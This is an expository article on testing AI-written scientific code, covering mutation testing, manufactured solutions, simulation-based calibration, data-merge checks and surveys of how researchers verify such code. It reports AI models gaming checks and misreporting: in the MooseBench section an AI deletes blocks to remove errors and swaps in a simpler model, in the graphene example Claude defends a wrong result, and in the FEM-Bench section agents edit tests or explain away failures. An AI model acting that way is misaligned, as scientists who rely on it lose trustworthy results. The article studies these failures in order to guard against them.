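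An AI can check research code more directly by running it. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had an AI system rerun the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles. It flagged differences from the published results in 3,460 of them, or 78%. Some of these may not be coding mistakes, since a typing error in a table would also cause a difference.

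A report of an error is easiest to trust when it comes with a test that demonstrates the error. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) inserted 564 bugs into four computer chip designs, and 68 of them changed how the design behaved but still passed every existing test. An AI system then compared records of the passing runs with the written specification. It exposed 41 of the 68 with new checks that failed on the faulty design and provably held for the original one. A scientist can similarly ask an AI reviewer for an input on which the program gives a wrong answer, work out the right answer independently, and keep the example as a new test.

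### Planting faults to see whether the tests notice

The chip experiment also showed which planted bugs the existing tests missed. Scientists can check their own tests the same way, by deliberately adding errors to their programs. Each added error is called a seeded fault, and a copy of the program that contains one is a mutant. The mutation score is the percentage of seeded faults that the tests catch, so tests that catch 15 of 20 score 75%.

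*Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) explains that testers have to use seeded faults in place of a program's real faults, which are unknown. Some seeded changes, such as adding two numbers in the opposite order, don't affect the output. No test of the output could detect these, so the tester should leave them out of the score.

The rod program provides a small example. Suppose the user can now set the temperature at each end, in degrees Celsius, and the program divides the rod into ten cells. The tester has four tests:

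- **Straight line:** with no heating and ends at 0 and 1 °C, the temperature must rise evenly along the rod.
- **Mirror:** reversing the heating and swapping the end temperatures must reverse the result.
- **Doubling:** doubling the heating and both end temperatures must double every temperature.
- **Manufactured solution:** with D = 1, a source term of −eˣ and ends at 1 and 2.718 °C, the temperature must be close to eˣ.

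The first three tests allow only for rounding error. The results in this table come from reasoning and calculation, not from an experiment:

| Fault | Straight line | Mirror | Doubling | Largest error against eˣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0.0002 °C |
| Uses D = 1.01 | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0.0023 °C |
| Always sets the right end to zero | Fails | Fails | Passes | 2.7 °C |
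| Gives the heating the wrong sign | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0.42 °C |
| Uses the heating of the next point to the left | Passes | Fails | Passes | 0.020 °C |
| Adds a constant heating of 0.1 | Fails | Passes | Fails | 0.013 °C |
| Resets temperatures below zero to zero | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0.0002 °C |

With a tolerance of 0.03 °C, about 1% of the highest temperature, the manufactured solution catches only two of the six faults. Adding the other three tests brings the total to four. Tightening the tolerance to 0.0003 °C helps more than adding tests, because the manufactured solution then catches five faults by itself and the correct program still passes.

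No tolerance would expose the last fault, because eˣ is never negative. If the tester uses eˣ − 2 instead, the temperature runs from −1 to 0.72 °C, and this one test catches all six faults.

### What experiments on scientific code found

*Mutation Sensitivity Testing* (Hook and Kelly, 2009) reached similar conclusions by experiment. It found that a few well-designed tests can detect many faults, and that tightening the tolerance often helps more than adding tests. The work began with Hook's thesis, *Using Code Mutation to Study Code Faults in Scientific Software* (2009), which used eight small numerical routines and 1,155 tests.

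Traditional mutation testing records only whether a test catches a fault. Hook also considered how much each fault changes the output, because a test misses any fault whose effect is within the tolerance. Hook found that tests have questionable value when the expected answer is uncertain by more than about 80%. A rough estimate of the answer can therefore still be useful when there is nothing better, but it will catch only large errors.

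Kelly and colleagues repeated part of this work on small functions and confirmed the effect of the tolerance. They recommend starting with random inputs, then adding tests at the boundaries where the physical behaviour changes and where the code switches from one rule to another. All of these experiments used short routines, so the results may not carry over fully to large research programs.

*MATmute*, a tool that grew out of this research, automates the process for MATLAB programs. It makes many copies of a program with one small change in each, runs the tester's inputs through them, and measures how much their outputs differ from the original's.

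Someone who has not read the code can ask a separate AI session to plant faults instead:

1. Finish the tests and fix their tolerances.
2. Give the AI a copy of the program, but not the tests, and ask for 20 versions with one realistic mistake in each.
3. Ask it to supply, for each version, an input that changes the answer, and run that input to confirm that it does.
4. Run the tests on every version and look at the ones that pass.

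The faults that survive often have something in common, such as affecting negative values or a column of the output that no test reads. *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026) uses mutants to find out which part of a program's output each evaluation method checks. Such a mutant could have revealed the field that rustar-aligner's main comparison missed.

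### High scores that hide wrong programs

Software developers often judge tests by their line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests (unrelated to the coverage of statistical intervals). Line coverage is easy to measure but is a poor guide to whether the answers are right. For example, suppose the falling-ball program is the single line h = gt², which is missing the ½. A test at t = 0 gives 100% line coverage, and the faulty program passes because the correct distance and the program's output are both zero.

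Programming contests show how often this matters. Contest websites accept a solution if it passes a fixed set of tests. Liu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Who Judges the Judge*, examined 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems, and found that 43.4% of the problems had accepted at least one wrong solution. In total they found 3,440 bugs, or about one for every 157 accepted solutions, so most accepted solutions were probably correct. But the tests for the wrong ones looked good by the usual measures:

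| Measure | Wrong solutions with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Line coverage | 88.2% |
| Branch coverage (every outcome of every condition) | 78.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.5% |

The mutation score was the hardest measure to satisfy, but nearly a third of the wrong solutions still had a perfect score. One likely reason is that mutants come from small changes to existing code. If a program has no code for a special case, such as two traps with the same number, changing its other lines does not produce a mutant that represents the omission. It therefore helps to plant faults by working from the written description and asking for versions that each leave out one requirement.

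A perfect score on a handful of faults is also weak evidence, as with Salari's ten out of ten in the blind test.

### What 300 passes show

Suppose a program fails on a share p of all possible inputs. The chance that it passes on n independently drawn inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If 300 random inputs all pass, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, the limit is about 3/n:

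| Inputs without a failure | Failure rate below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A failure rate below 1% may still be too high. If a script cleans 200,000 rows of data one at a time, 1% would be 2,000 wrong rows. A fault that affects one input in 10,000 would pass 300 tests 97% of the time, but would probably affect about 20 of the 200,000 rows.

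The limit also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. The one-pass variance formula, for instance, could pass on 300 lists of small numbers and still fail on lists of large ones. The tester should therefore draw inputs that resemble the research data, and test rare but important cases separately. The limit also does not cover failures that the test cannot detect.

Running the same 300 inputs again adds no information about other inputs. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes its writer's former employer, a chip company that used about 20% of its test computers to repeat old tests and 80% to generate and run new ones. Old tests are still useful for checking that a later change has not brought back a bug. But if the program fails on input 250 and the AI repairs it, the first 249 passes apply only to the old version, and the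 tester has to start counting again with 300 new inputs.

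## Errors that pass all of these tests

Even good tests only check whether a program solves the problem the tester wrote down, on inputs the tester chose. Scientists need other checks to find out whether they have written down the wrong problem, given the program the wrong data, run it under conditions that no test covered, or drawn a conclusion that a correct result does not support.

### Solving the wrong problem

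If a scientist ignores air resistance when modeling a falling basketball, the known answers, manufactured solutions and simulated data all come from the same wrong equation. The code therefore passes the tests, just as code for a wrong statistical model passes simulation-based calibration (SBC). Timing a real basketball's fall would reveal the mistake.

An AI can also solve the wrong problem when the scientist has described the right one. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often this happens with MOOSE, an open-source platform for simulating heat, fluids, stress and other physics. A MOOSE user writes an input file of named blocks, most of which add one term to the equations or set one condition at a boundary. For example, `HeatConduction` adds the spread of heat through a material, and `TimeDerivative` adds the change in temperature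 over time. In one example, an AI was asked to simulate how a steel rod's temperature changes over time, but it left out `TimeDerivative`. The simulation ran without an error but calculated only the final, steady temperatures.

Because each block has a fixed meaning, software can work out which equations a file contains without running it. The researchers' benchmark, MooseBench, uses this to check 220 cases, which range from steady heat flow to materials that bend permanently:

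1. For each plain-language description, an expert wrote a correct input file.
2. The software looked up every block of that file in a table, and listed the equation terms, boundary conditions, starting values and coefficients, and whether the solution changes over time.
3. It did the same for the AI's file and compared the two lists.

The score is 1 minus the weighted share of items that do not match. A missing time derivative has a weight of 4, and a wrong number has a weight of 1. If the items in a simple problem had weights of 4, 3, 2 and 2, a file that lacked only the time derivative would score 7/11, or 0.64. Song and colleagues count a score below 0.85 as wrong physics.

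They then let three AI models repair their files with one of two kinds of feedback. One was the log from trying to run the file. The other was a list of differences between the equations in the file and the intended ones. The percentages are shares of all 220 cases:

| AI model | Feedback | Ran, right physics | Ran, wrong physics | Did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Run log | 43.2% | 40.0% | 16.8% |
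| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 60.0% | 31.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Run log | 42.3% | 40.0% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 56.8% | 30.0% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Run log | 35.0% | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 60.0% | 27.7% | 12.3% |

With only the run log, about half of the files that ran had the wrong physics, compared with about a third with feedback about the equations. A file counted as having run if it began solving before its first error or went two seconds without an error, so some of these files may never have reached a solution. Newer models may do better.

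The run log helps so little partly because an AI can remove an error by deleting the block that causes it. In one case, a file for an elastic material referred to a property that it did not define. When asked to fix any problems, the AI deleted the blocks that calculate stress, and the score fell from 0.61 to 0. In another test, the researchers told DeepSeek to prioritize getting the file to run. It replaced a two-dimensional model of a steel part absorbing heat and carbon with a one-dimensional model that included temperature but not carbon, and MOOSE accepted the file.

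To give feedback about the equations during repair, the software compared the file with the AI's own reading of the description, because a real user would have no expert's file. If the AI had misread the description, the feedback could confirm the misreading. Scientists can avoid this by writing the equations and boundary conditions themselves.

A high score does not mean that the answer is right. The score does not assess mesh quality, solver convergence, discretisation error or agreement with measurements. Wrong numbers also lower it only slightly. Of 766 imperfect files that AI models wrote without repair, 12.5% had mistakes only in coefficients or material properties, and their average score was 0.94. A conductivity of 0.3 instead of 3 could be accepted as correct physics, although heat would spread ten times too slowly.

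A manufactured solution could expose that wrong conductivity, and some missing terms as well, if the tester builds it from the intended equation. Suppose the temperature of a rod should satisfy

∂T/∂t − ∂²T/∂x² = f

and the tester chooses T = e⁻ᵗ sin(πx). The source term is then (π² − 1)e⁻ᵗ sin(πx). A file without the time derivative solves −∂²T/∂x² = f instead, so its answer is too low by a factor of 1 − 1/π². That is an error of about 10%, which refining the grid does not remove. But if the tester derived the source term from the AI's file, it would be π²e⁻ᵗ sin(πx). The file would then reproduce the chosen function, and the test would pass.

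The test misses many of these errors even when its source term comes from the intended equation. It needs its own boundary and starting values, and entering them overwrites any wrong ones in the file. This gap is serious because 56% to 66% of the files that the three models wrote without repair had a wrong or missing boundary condition. The tester has to compare the boundary and starting values in the original file with the written description, line by line.

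### Asking an AI what the program solves

A scientist who cannot read the code could ask a second AI whether its physics is right. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 32 textbook-style solvers and a faulty version of each, with mistakes such as a reversed sign. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged 93% of the programs correctly from the code alone, and about 2 percentage points more after running them. When the older Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly called a program faulty, 31% of its explanations missed every real fault.

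Eight open-weight models did much worse on a related task, judging whether a program, its equations, a description and its output all agreed. They reported a disagreement in 63% of the sets with faulty code, but also in 47% of the sets with no fault. Many of the planted faults made the solution grow without limit or oscillate, so an error as subtle as D = 1.01 would probably be harder to find.

The AI that wrote the program is a poor judge of it. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no training in fluid flow or heat transfer used AI to simulate graphene growth, in which methane deposits carbon on hot copper foil and growth slows as the surface fills up. In one version by Claude Opus 4.6, carbon covered 98.5% of the surface within half a second, about 200 times too fast. The program still passed two property checks, because it conserved mass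 almost perfectly and kept coverage between 0 and 100%. When the researcher questioned the speed, Claude defended it three times with plausible physics. One cause of the error was an upside-down formula for the gas density.

A rough calculation by hand would have been enough to reject the result. A full layer takes about 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles of carbon per square metre, and the corrected model deposits about 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ moles per second on a bare surface. At that rate, a layer would form in about 90 seconds. This is one person's experience with one simulation, but the calculation needs only two numbers, which a scientist can look up before asking for any code.

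### A correct program with the wrong data

Simulated data have the right units and labels because the tester created them. Real data and settings may have the wrong units or labels, and a correct program will still process them.

In Chiang and He's project, GPT-5.4 also set the speed of the gas entering the tube to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The test at that stage checked that the gas in the centre moved twice as fast as the gas at the inlet, which is true at any inlet speed. The error remained for 13 more prompts. The correct speed can be calculated from the experiment's settings. The gas supply is 100.5 cubic centimetres per minute at normal pressure, or 1.675 per second, and the gas expands about 1,044-fold at the low pressure in the tube. Dividing the expanded flow by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives 3.45 metres per second.

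*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives another example, in which a time step of 3 femtoseconds corrupted the thermodynamics of a simulation without crashing it. The paper argues that only reading the script can reveal such silent errors. This seems too pessimistic for a time step, since a scientist can rerun the simulation with half the step and see whether the results change.

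In data analysis, the program often uses the wrong rows. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that an existing AI agent returned a wrong answer that looked normal on 405 of 1,054 data-analysis tasks. In one of these, it merged two tables by year and lost a year without warning. The researchers' own system checks many steps against the data before or after carrying them out. For example, it rejects a search for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". It still gave 289 wrong answers that looked normal on the same tasks.

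The improvement was uneven. Errors in transforming the data, such as bad merges, fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of the delivered answers. Errors in choosing the data or the scope of the question fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This makes sense, because the data can show that a merge has lost a year but not which years the scientist meant to study. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a medical analysis that selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. Both columns contain valid dates, so no automatic check on the values would detect the mistake.

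A misread file is easier to detect. In a case from *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), three files each held 8,760 hourly measurements but no column names. The program read the first row of measurements as the names and, without an error message, produced a merged table 260 times too long. A rule flagging any table that grows more than fivefold caught the problem on a sample of 100 rows.

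Other mistakes don't change the number of rows. If one assistant recorded 20 of the ecologist's 200 insect catches in ounces instead of grams, an average catch of 14 grams would appear as about 0.5. The overall average would fall to 12.6, which looks plausible. The merge script would still pass every property test, because it would copy the wrong numbers unchanged. Plotting each assistant's catches separately would expose the mistake.

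Complete-looking output is weak evidence that the code is correct. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) had AI models prepare 102 variables from a long-running British survey, then compared the results cell by cell with a version made by experienced researchers. The best model produced 99.7% of the variables, but about one in seven of those did not match closely enough to count as correct. These were small models that run on ordinary computers, so the leading models may well do better.

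Most scientists have no finished dataset to compare with, but they can prepare 30 randomly chosen rows by hand from the original records. If a mistake affects 10% of the rows, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 will show it. Printing the number of rows left after each step also helps, because the scientist can compare these counts with the number of exclusions they expect.

### Conditions that no test covered

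Tests usually use small problems because these run quickly. Suppose the rod program starts with every temperature at zero and updates them all in rounds, calculating each new value from its two neighbours and the heating. The AI has set a limit of 10,000 rounds, which is more than enough for the earlier tests with 10, 20 and 40 cells. With 200 cells, the program stops while the temperatures are still 29% too low and returns them without a warning. The tester should run at least one test at the size the research needs, and ask the AI to make the program report whenever it reaches a limit.

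Running the same code on another computer can also change the answer, as happened with the chemistry scripts that matched their files by position. According to Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi, found the problem in 2019 while checking results from a search for cancer drugs in cyanobacteria.

A molecule can take several shapes. The scripts average the predicted signals of these shapes, giving more weight to shapes with lower energy, so pairing the wrong files gives a shape the wrong weight.

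Suppose 90% of the molecules have a shape with a signal at 173.4, and 10% have one with a signal at 171.4. The correct average is 173.2. If the computer lists one set of files in reverse, the weights swap and the average becomes 171.6.

The errors in Luo's case were below 1 part per million, but the group was trying to distinguish eight forms of a molecule that give very similar signals. Chemistry World notes that errors elsewhere could be much larger, because the scripts could mix up any two shapes.

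A Python forum thread, also titled *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, explains that the scripts' developers missed the problem because they had tested on a system that sorted the files. Computing reports that the scripts gave the right answer on the Mavericks version of macOS but a wrong one on the later Mojave version. Sorting both sets of files by name fixes the fault. To catch similar faults, a scientist can rerun one known-answer test on every new computer and after every major update.

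To find rare branches that the tests missed, the scientist can ask the AI to make the program count how often each condition in the code applies, both in the tests and in the research run. If a rule that resets negative concentrations applied 40 times in the research run but never in a test, it needs a test of its own. The program can also store the smallest and largest inputs tested and warn when the real data fall outside that range.

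### A correct answer to a different question

Suppose 20 schools each choose whether to use a new teaching method that has no effect. Ten schools are well funded and average 55 points on a test, while the other ten average 45. Eight of the well-funded schools adopt the method, but only two of the others do. The schools that use the method then average 53 points, and the rest average 47.

A program that reports a 6-point difference is correct, and knowing whether a school uses the method helps predict its score. But the difference comes entirely from funding, so a scientist would be wrong to conclude that the method raises scores by 6 points.

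Planting an effect in simulated data would not reveal this error if the simulator assigned the method at random, because the simulation would then be built on the same assumption the scientist made. Randomly reassigning the method among the real schools would not help either, because the error comes from the link between funding and the method, and reassignment breaks that link.

Comparing schools with similar funding gives the right answer here, a difference of zero in both groups. But schools may also differ in ways that nobody recorded. The most reliable remedy is to assign the method at random before the study begins. When that is impossible, the scientist should at least write down how each school came to use the method and ask a colleague what else could explain the difference.

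AI models also draw conclusions that their analyses do not support. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) sorts models' errors in data analysis into five types, one of which is an unsupported final conclusion. These conclusions were most common in statistical inference tasks, at 10.2%. The researchers recorded only the first error in each answer, so this figure excludes unsupported conclusions that came after another mistake.

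### What verification promises

Defenders of these methods can reply that showing the model is right is the task of validation, not verification. Roache warned that validation can mislead if verification has not come first.

For example, suppose a program for the falling ball uses h = gt², without the ½, and estimates g from real drops of 10 to 50 metres. It gets 4.905, half the true value. It then correctly predicts that a drop from 60 metres will take 3.50 seconds, because the error in g cancels the error in the formula. The program passes validation, but its value of g will cause errors if used elsewhere. A known-answer test would have exposed the mistake.

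A faulty program can even do better in validation than a correct one. On the ten-cell grid, the rod program that wrongly uses D = 1.01 would agree with precise measurements of a real rod better than the correct program would, because the faulty program's two errors nearly cancel there.

The defenders are right about the basketball and the teaching method, but their reply does not cover most of the MooseBench errors. An input file that omits the time derivative does not solve the problem its user intended, so it fails verification by the usual definition. Song and colleagues point out that traditional verification and validation assume the input file already contains the right equations, which was a safer assumption when scientists wrote the file themselves.

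The table below shows which errors each kind of test can find if the tester works out the expected answers independently and sets tight tolerances. It is based on reasoning from the examples, not on an experiment. The planted parameters category includes SBC. "Sometimes" means that the result depends on the tester's choices. For instance, a property test can expose a wrong equation if the tester knows from another source that a falling basketball's speed must level off.

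| Error | Known answers | Manufactured solutions | Planted parameters | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code has a wrong coefficient | Sometimes | Caught | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| The code leaves out a term of the intended equation | Sometimes | Caught | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| The scientist's own equation is wrong | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes |
| A setting or measurement has the wrong value or unit | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes |
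| A merge loses or repeats rows | Sometimes | Missed | Sometimes | Caught |
| The research uses a size, value or computer that no test covered | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A causal claim rests on a predictive fit | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Missed |

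## Which scientists can use which tests

Most scientists check AI-written code less thoroughly than any of these tests would. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, collected 527 written accounts from researchers who program. Each person described one recent task, how they had used AI for it, and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. The researchers could classify 506 of the accounts, and some people mentioned more than one check:

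| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Compared with an earlier or known result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

These figures are minimums, because people may not have reported everything they did. The researchers counted answers that said only that the code was "tested" as running it. In the same sample, 28.7% said they regularly use unit tests.

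People's confidence in their own checking was not associated with which checks they reported, or how many. It was higher among those who trusted the AI more (a correlation of 0.33) and those who thought they could do the task alone (0.30). Confidence therefore seems to be a poor sign that someone has tested a program, although short written answers are a crude measure and could have missed a real link.

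The survey ran in July and August 2025, and almost all respondents worked in the United States, mostly at universities. About 62% mainly used ChatGPT, and only 1.4% mainly used Claude Code, an agent that can run and test its own code. Agents have spread since then. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 20% had adopted them.

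### What most requests need

The tasks in the accounts suggest which tests would be useful most often. Data handling made up 23.9% of the tasks, plotting 19.8%, debugging 17.4%, mathematical and scientific computing 11.7%, and statistical analysis 10.9%. Manufactured solutions suit only the differential equations within mathematical and scientific computing, and simulation-based calibration (SBC) suits only the Bayesian models within statistical analysis, which are probably few. Small known-answer cases, planted data and simple properties would fit most of the other requests. This is an inference from the tasks, since the survey did not measure which tests would have worked. It also ignores how important each request was, although one faulty solver can affect a whole thesis.

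Some researchers already check AI-written code against known answers. One made two small data files whose correct result was easy to work out, and ran the AI's code on them. Another used a small dataset with a known regression result.

In 31 of the 88 debugging accounts, scientists checked the fix only by running the code. But an error message can disappear because the AI deleted the step that caused it. The scientist should rerun the input that failed and one that already worked, and compare both results with the expected ones. For a plot, it is often enough to compare three or four points with the data.

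The table lists a suggested first test for each of five kinds of scientist. These suggestions are judgements based on the evidence so far, because nobody seems to have compared the tests across fields.

| Scientist | First test | Computing time | First obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves differential equations | Manufactured solution on three grids | Seconds to hours | Adding the source term |
| Builds Bayesian models | SBC | Minutes to weeks | Writing a separate simulator |
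| Runs standard statistics on experiments | Planted effect | Minutes | Describing the design exactly |
| Processes sequence data | Positive and negative controls | Seconds | Knowing what the controls should show |
| Merges surveys | Small file with answers worked out by hand | Seconds | Learning what the codes mean |

### Solving differential equations

This scientist needs the equation in writing, the expected order of accuracy, and either a program that accepts a source term or an exact solution of the original equation. The scientist can ask the AI which numerical scheme it used and look up the scheme's order in a textbook.

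The computing time depends mainly on the number of dimensions. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. If the time step also halves, the amount of computation grows 16-fold. When the coarsest grid takes one minute, the next takes 16 minutes and the third over four hours. In one dimension, the same three runs would take 21 minutes in total. Starting with a very coarse grid therefore makes sense.

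The test mesh should have the same kind of shape as the mesh used in the research. In an experiment in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for vibrating three-dimensional structures and tested it only on a perfect cube. The program passed those tests but failed on a distorted mesh. A likely reason is that some terms that account for slanted edges are zero in a cube, so a mistake in them has no effect there.

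### Building Bayesian models

The cost of SBC is the number of fits multiplied by the time per fit. With eight processors, each running one fit at a time, the waiting times are roughly:

| Time per fit | 10 fits | 100 fits | 1,000 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 13 minutes | 2 hours |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 hours | 21 hours |
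| 5 hours | 10 hours | 3 days | 26 days |

Many models are in the first two rows. In Modrák's animal droppings example, the slowest of the first ten fits of the corrected model took two seconds. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how consistently AI models make decisions, used 999 fits for each of its statistical models. Each fit took between a few seconds and a few minutes, and the whole project could run overnight on eight processors. Someone whose model takes five hours to fit could start with ten fits, or shorten each fit by simulating smaller datasets.

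Memory can be a tighter limit than time. According to the documentation of the R software *Package 'SBC'*, 1,000 fits of even quite a simple model can easily fill 32 gigabytes of memory. The user can avoid this by setting the package to keep only the ranks and summaries.

The simulator is the harder part, and it has to be separate from the program it tests. *What is SBC?*, the package's introductory guide, says that ideally one person writes the simulator and another writes the model. The guide compares this with drug trials, where two teams write the analysis separately and their results must match. A statistical model is usually short, so writing it twice takes little work.

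A scientist working alone can write the simulator as a simple loop that creates one measurement at a time, even if the model handles them all at once. One of the package's developers writes in *Simulation-based calibration checking (SBC) is stronger than you thought!* (2022) that SBC takes some extra work to set up but saves time in the long run by revealing bugs early.

### Running standard statistics on an experiment

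A script that compares two groups usually calls a well-tested routine from R or Python, so an error is more likely to come from the AI choosing the wrong routine or giving it the wrong columns. Running the script on simulated data with a known effect checks for both mistakes, provided the simulated file has the same layout as the real one.

Suppose an experimenter weighs 20 mice before and after giving them a drug. The mice's weights have a standard deviation of 3 grams, and each weighing has an error of about 0.5 grams. The tester builds a loss of 1 gram per mouse into the test data.

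The correct analysis subtracts each mouse's first weight from its second, so the differences between mice cancel out. The average loss then has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/20), or 0.16 grams, and the script should detect the drug's effect almost every time. If the AI's script treats the two sets of weights as coming from different mice, it reports a standard error of about 0.96 grams and almost never finds the effect. Its estimates still average 1 gram, so checking them alone would not reveal the mistake.

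Simulating a thousand experiments takes a few minutes at most. An AI can write the simulator from a description such as "20 mice, each weighed twice", but the experimenter has to supply it. The description should also include whether mice shared cages and whether different people weighed them.

AI makes it easy to try one analysis after another until something looks significant, and testing the code on simulated data with a planted effect cannot show how many analyses someone tried. *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* (Auslander, 2026, *PLOS Computational Biology*) advises researchers to choose the statistical test themselves before analysing the data.

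### Processing sequence data

Biologists already use controls in the laboratory: positive controls, which should give a signal, and negative controls, which should not. *4 tests before you trust vibe-coded results* (Tang, 2026) recommends using controls to test code as well.

Real data often already contain both kinds of control, and checking them takes seconds and needs no new data. In RNA samples from women, expression of RPS4Y1 and DDX3Y should be close to zero because these genes are on the Y chromosome, while expression of XIST should be high. If the pattern is reversed, Tang advises checking the sample labels first.

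Tang, a director of bioinformatics, describes a script that Claude Code wrote to highlight a gene on a plot. The script ran without errors but used the identifier of a different gene. Tang noticed because the intended gene should have been highly active, and the highlighted point was not where such a gene would appear on the plot.

These controls leave gaps. Suppose a study has 12 women and 12 men, and the code swaps the labels of two people at random. The sex genes reveal the swap only if it involves a man and a woman, which happens 52% of the time. A control for a few genes also says little about the other thousands. Tang therefore suggests three further tests:

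- **Look at the raw output.** In a genome browser, which shows where each sequence matched the genome, RNA sequences should pile up over the parts of genes that cells keep in their RNA.
- **Enter nonsense.** An empty file or misspelled gene names should produce an error, not a tidy table.
- **Compare with an established tool.** If a trusted program can do part of the job, the overlapping results should agree.

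The comparison needs a working copy of the older tool and some skill in running it, which may be difficult for a biologist who mostly works in the laboratory. A sample of 10,000 sequences keeps the computing time short.

Auslander would not accept these tests as a substitute for understanding the code. Auslander thinks researchers should use AI-generated code only if they could have worked out the underlying algorithm themselves, and should verify every line. This standard would exclude many people who now rely on AI to program.

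Auslander presents the rule as a principle, not as the result of an experiment, and someone reading the code can miss mistakes such as the biased estimate of g. But the rule makes sense where tests are weak. When a biologist has no controls, no older tool to compare against and no way to work out a small case by hand, someone who can read the code should do so before the biologist publishes the result.

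### Merging surveys

A study from before AI-written code shows what can go wrong. It concluded that couples were more likely to divorce if the wife fell seriously ill. According to HuffPost (2015), the code had counted people who left the study as divorced, and the error came to light when colleagues at another university could not reproduce the result.

Retraction Watch's *Divorce study felled by a coding error gets a second chance* (2015) reports that the faulty code counted 32% of marriages as ending in divorce, while the corrected figure was 6%.

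A file with five invented couples would have exposed this mistake. If one couple divorces, one partner dies, one couple leaves the study and two stay married, the divorce rate should be 20%, but the faulty code would give 40%. The test works only if the scientist thinks to include a couple who leave, so it helps to add one invented case for every code in the survey's codebook.

In the faulty analysis, fewer than 1% of couples also appeared to have dropped out. Comparing this with the survey's own record of how many people left would have shown that something was wrong. Such totals are useful checks after any merge, as are the properties from the insect-trap example.

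The scientist should also tabulate each variable by survey and year. If the share of smokers jumps from 20% to 80% between two surveys, one of them probably coded "no" as 1. But a sudden change can be real. TTIC's *Demo 3 · Code*, a teaching example, describes merged monthly files in which April 2020 looks far too low. Counting the rows in the original April file shows whether the merge lost data. In this case it had not, and April was low because the city had shut down.

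Scientists may not be allowed to show confidential data to an AI. In *Verifying and Citing*, a guide for students and researchers, Furst (2026) suggests giving the AI an invented example with the same structure instead. If the scientist works out the correct result for that example, the example can also serve as a known-answer test.

### Whether an AI can write the tests

AI does much of the typing, but scientists still have to decide what to test. Hamdi and colleagues extended FEM-Bench, the engineering benchmark, to 17 harder tasks and tried 15 newer models. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best tests, 82.6% of which met that standard, and 82.4% of its programs were correct. Scientists therefore can't assume that the AI that writes the best code also writes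 the best tests.

The models could not run anything in that part of the study. In another part, six models worked as agents that could run and revise their code. They submitted 926 programs, of which 249 were wrong. Hamdi and colleagues had other AI models classify what was wrong with the agents' own checks, and many had more than one weakness. The last column is a suggestion based on these results:

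| Weakness | Share of the 249 | What the scientist can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% | The conditions the research will use |
| Relied on general rules, such as symmetry | 70.3% | At least one exact number |
| Shared a mistake with the program | 28.5% | An answer from another source |
| Changed the test or explained away a failure | 12.0% | Tests the agent cannot edit |
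| Changed the program after the last test | 6.0% | A final run of every test |
| Allowed errors that were too large | 4.4% | A tolerance, with a reason |

The researchers then gave the two jobs to different models. One wrote the program. The other wrote tests from the description, without seeing the source code, and decided when the program was finished. In 170 runs, only 16 of the final programs were wrong. With GPT-6 Astra as the programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, a run cost about $0.77.

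In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for a stretchy material that matched an exact solution to about 11 decimal places. GPT-6 Astra, which was testing the program, still found failures with other loads and meshes. It then tried moving the whole boundary by the same distance, which should shift the material without deforming it. The program moved an interior point to the wrong place, which led Claude to find an incorrect derivative.

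This is encouraging, but the study did not try either of these two models alone with the ability to run code, so some of the improvement may have come from running the code rather than from having a separate tester. The tasks also came with detailed descriptions of the physics, inputs and required outputs, which gave the tester much more to work with than a scientist's two-sentence request would.

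Furst advises that "at least one check should come from you". For most scientists, this means supplying a written description, one answer from an independent source, and the range of inputs the research will use.

### How much testing is enough

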